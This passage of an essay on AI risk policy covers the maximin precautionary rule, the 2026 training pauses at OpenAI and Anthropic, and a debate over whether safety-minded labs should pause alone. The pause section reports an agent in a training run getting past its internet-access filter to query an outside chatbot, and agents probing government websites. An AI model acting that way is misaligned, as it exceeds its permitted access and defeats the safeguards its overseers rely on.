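People who worry most about such failures often appeal to precaution, the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before it has proof. The strictest version is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Consider a simplified choice about superintelligence:

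| | People can control it | People can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| Build it now | Very large benefits | Extinction |
| Do not build it | Life continues as before | Life continues as before |

The worst result of building advanced AI is extinction, and the worst result of not building it is ordinary life, so maximin favours not building it, whether the chance of losing control is one in three or one in a trillion. Maximin shares this insensitivity to probability with Pascal's wager and with the argument for banning recombinant DNA research that Stich criticised.

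The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), considers the maximin rule terrible for regulation in general but sensible in some circumstances. If the worst case is likely enough, or bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify preventing it. The rule can also be attractive when extreme outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, or when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein is wary of it if preventing the danger would cost a great deal or rule out very large gains.

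AI meets only some of these conditions. The worst case is as bad as any could be, and nobody has a reliable probability for it. But a ban might prevent medical advances that would save millions of lives. Sunstein's conditions therefore support inexpensive precautions, such as testing a system in a sealed environment before release, much more strongly than they support a permanent ban.

The table is also biased against building AI, because it leaves out everything that could go wrong if people don't build it. A careless government might build superintelligence in secret after the careful ones had stopped. A pandemic might kill everyone when AI could have designed a vaccine in time. If both rows contain extinction, their worst cases are equally bad and maximin can't choose between them. Extinction may well be far less likely in the second row, but choosing that row for this reason brings back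 the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without.

Growiec and Prettner reach an equally cautious conclusion without using maximin. They calculate that if the risk of extinction can't be cut to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI. Their calculation uses expected welfare and a realistic level of risk aversion, so a critic can dispute the result by using different numbers. Critics can't dispute maximin that way, so it is a poor basis for a policy that people with different estimates have to agree on.

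### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

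A larger pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. By early December, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

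These decisions followed the reasoning of an airline that grounds a type of aircraft after an engine fails. A safeguard had failed, the company didn't yet know how to prevent it from failing again, and continuing would have exposed other people to the same fault. The argument doesn't depend on an estimate of p(doom) or a count of future people, and it would be just as good if superintelligence were impossible. Its weakness is that each company decided for itself when the problem was fixed, a decision aviation regulators don't normally leave to the airline.

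In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. *AI #197* reports that a second essay sets out what Amodei wants from legislation, and that OpenAI has since let in evaluators of some kind. OpenAI has also published figures for how well its unfinished models predict text, and has suggested using this measure to track the pace of progress.

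Besides citing past accidents, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to help improve itself across the industry, so future systems may arrive before anyone has learnt to test the present ones. Mowshowitz's *The Curve Bends You* describes the same fear inside the companies. They hope to use today's AI to learn how to make its successors safe, but worry that they are moving too fast to make even today's AI reliable. He reports that some people consider this a decent plan while giving it something like a 10% chance of killing everyone.

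A 10% risk is far too high to be Pascalian, but as Thornley's coin shows, the size of a risk doesn't determine whether pacing would reduce it. Anthropic's evaluators can find problems at Anthropic, but a general slowdown needs its competitors and other governments to take part, so the argument for one is limited by how likely they are to do so.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander and Mowshowitz disagreed about whether safety-minded companies should stop building superintelligence even if their rivals carry on. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* criticises the view that they should stop and that their employees should resign. He calls this position "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", or SURA. Mowshowitz defended most of it in a reply on 2 November.

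They agree that a global pause would be best. Alexander calls that Plan A, thinks it probably won't happen, and wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, as the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the most safety-minded companies would race to widen their lead. When AI was about to become dangerous, they would pause together and use the lead to make one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies caught up. If the careful companies stopped now, they would have no lead to use.

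The disagreement is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if every major developer pauses, and 25% if they all race with a careful company in front. Suppose also that a general pause has a 10% chance of happening if the careful company stays in the race. The overall risk is then:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25% = 23%

If the company stops, it loses its influence over the race but may persuade others to stop too. The table shows how likely a general pause would have to become for stopping to reduce the overall risk.

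| What the company does | Risk if the others keep racing | Chance of a general pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for good, and its absence matters a lot | 35% | Above 40% |
| Stops for good, and its absence matters little | 27% | Above 18% |
| Stops for three months, then resumes if nobody follows | 26% | Above 14% |

Alexander's view resembles the first row. The last row is close to a proposal in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), which accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. Under this proposal, a company would stop its capabilities work, move staff to safety and products, and resume training if the others didn't pause. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a company can do something like this, although it was responding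 to its own accidents rather than trying to persuade its rivals.

Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would more readily promise to pause if others do. Such a promise requires a company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

The estimates in this argument are weak. Alexander puts the overall risk of AI catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. His reason is that the world would then be much better prepared than he expects, so the risk would be a little less than half of 25%. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Habryka's position is stronger, because we can't learn how long the technical work would take by halving a guess.

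There is a little more evidence about whether resignations raise awareness. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress that month, and about six turned up. The Hugging Face break-in was also in the news, so Coxon's resignation doesn't explain all of this attention, and AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's polling. But the effect was large enough to cast doubt on Alexander's claim that resignations don't help a global pause.

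Mowshowitz also has a moral objection that can't be answered with the table. He thinks people who help to build something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason, and that "someone else will do it anyway" isn't one. He accepts that costs and benefits can sometimes justify doing wrong. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he has repeatedly ranked a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

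None of these arguments depends on a tiny probability. Alexander compares survival chances in the tens of percent, and Mowshowitz's moral objection would still apply even if no one else were ever born. A single employee's resignation usually has a very small effect, but so does a single vote.

Buterin's objection comes closest to an acausal argument. He appeals to the Golden Rule and to Kant, and says we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because every company can tell itself that it is the good one and must therefore get there first. Unlike an argument from functional decision theory, his doesn't need the companies' decisions to be correlated. His rule is moral, and someone could follow it while expecting every rival to ignore it.

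There is also an ordinary causal reason to worry about companies that trust their own judgement. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a system. This can happen even when every company makes an honest estimate, so a company that finds itself leading the race should suspect that it has underestimated the danger.

The language of decision theory appears elsewhere in the debate. One heading in *AI #195* reads "Burning Down the Commons Is Also Bad Decision Theory", followed by the advice to honour deals. A company has reason to follow that advice even if it doesn't accept functional decision theory, because breaking its word about a pause will make the next one harder to negotiate.
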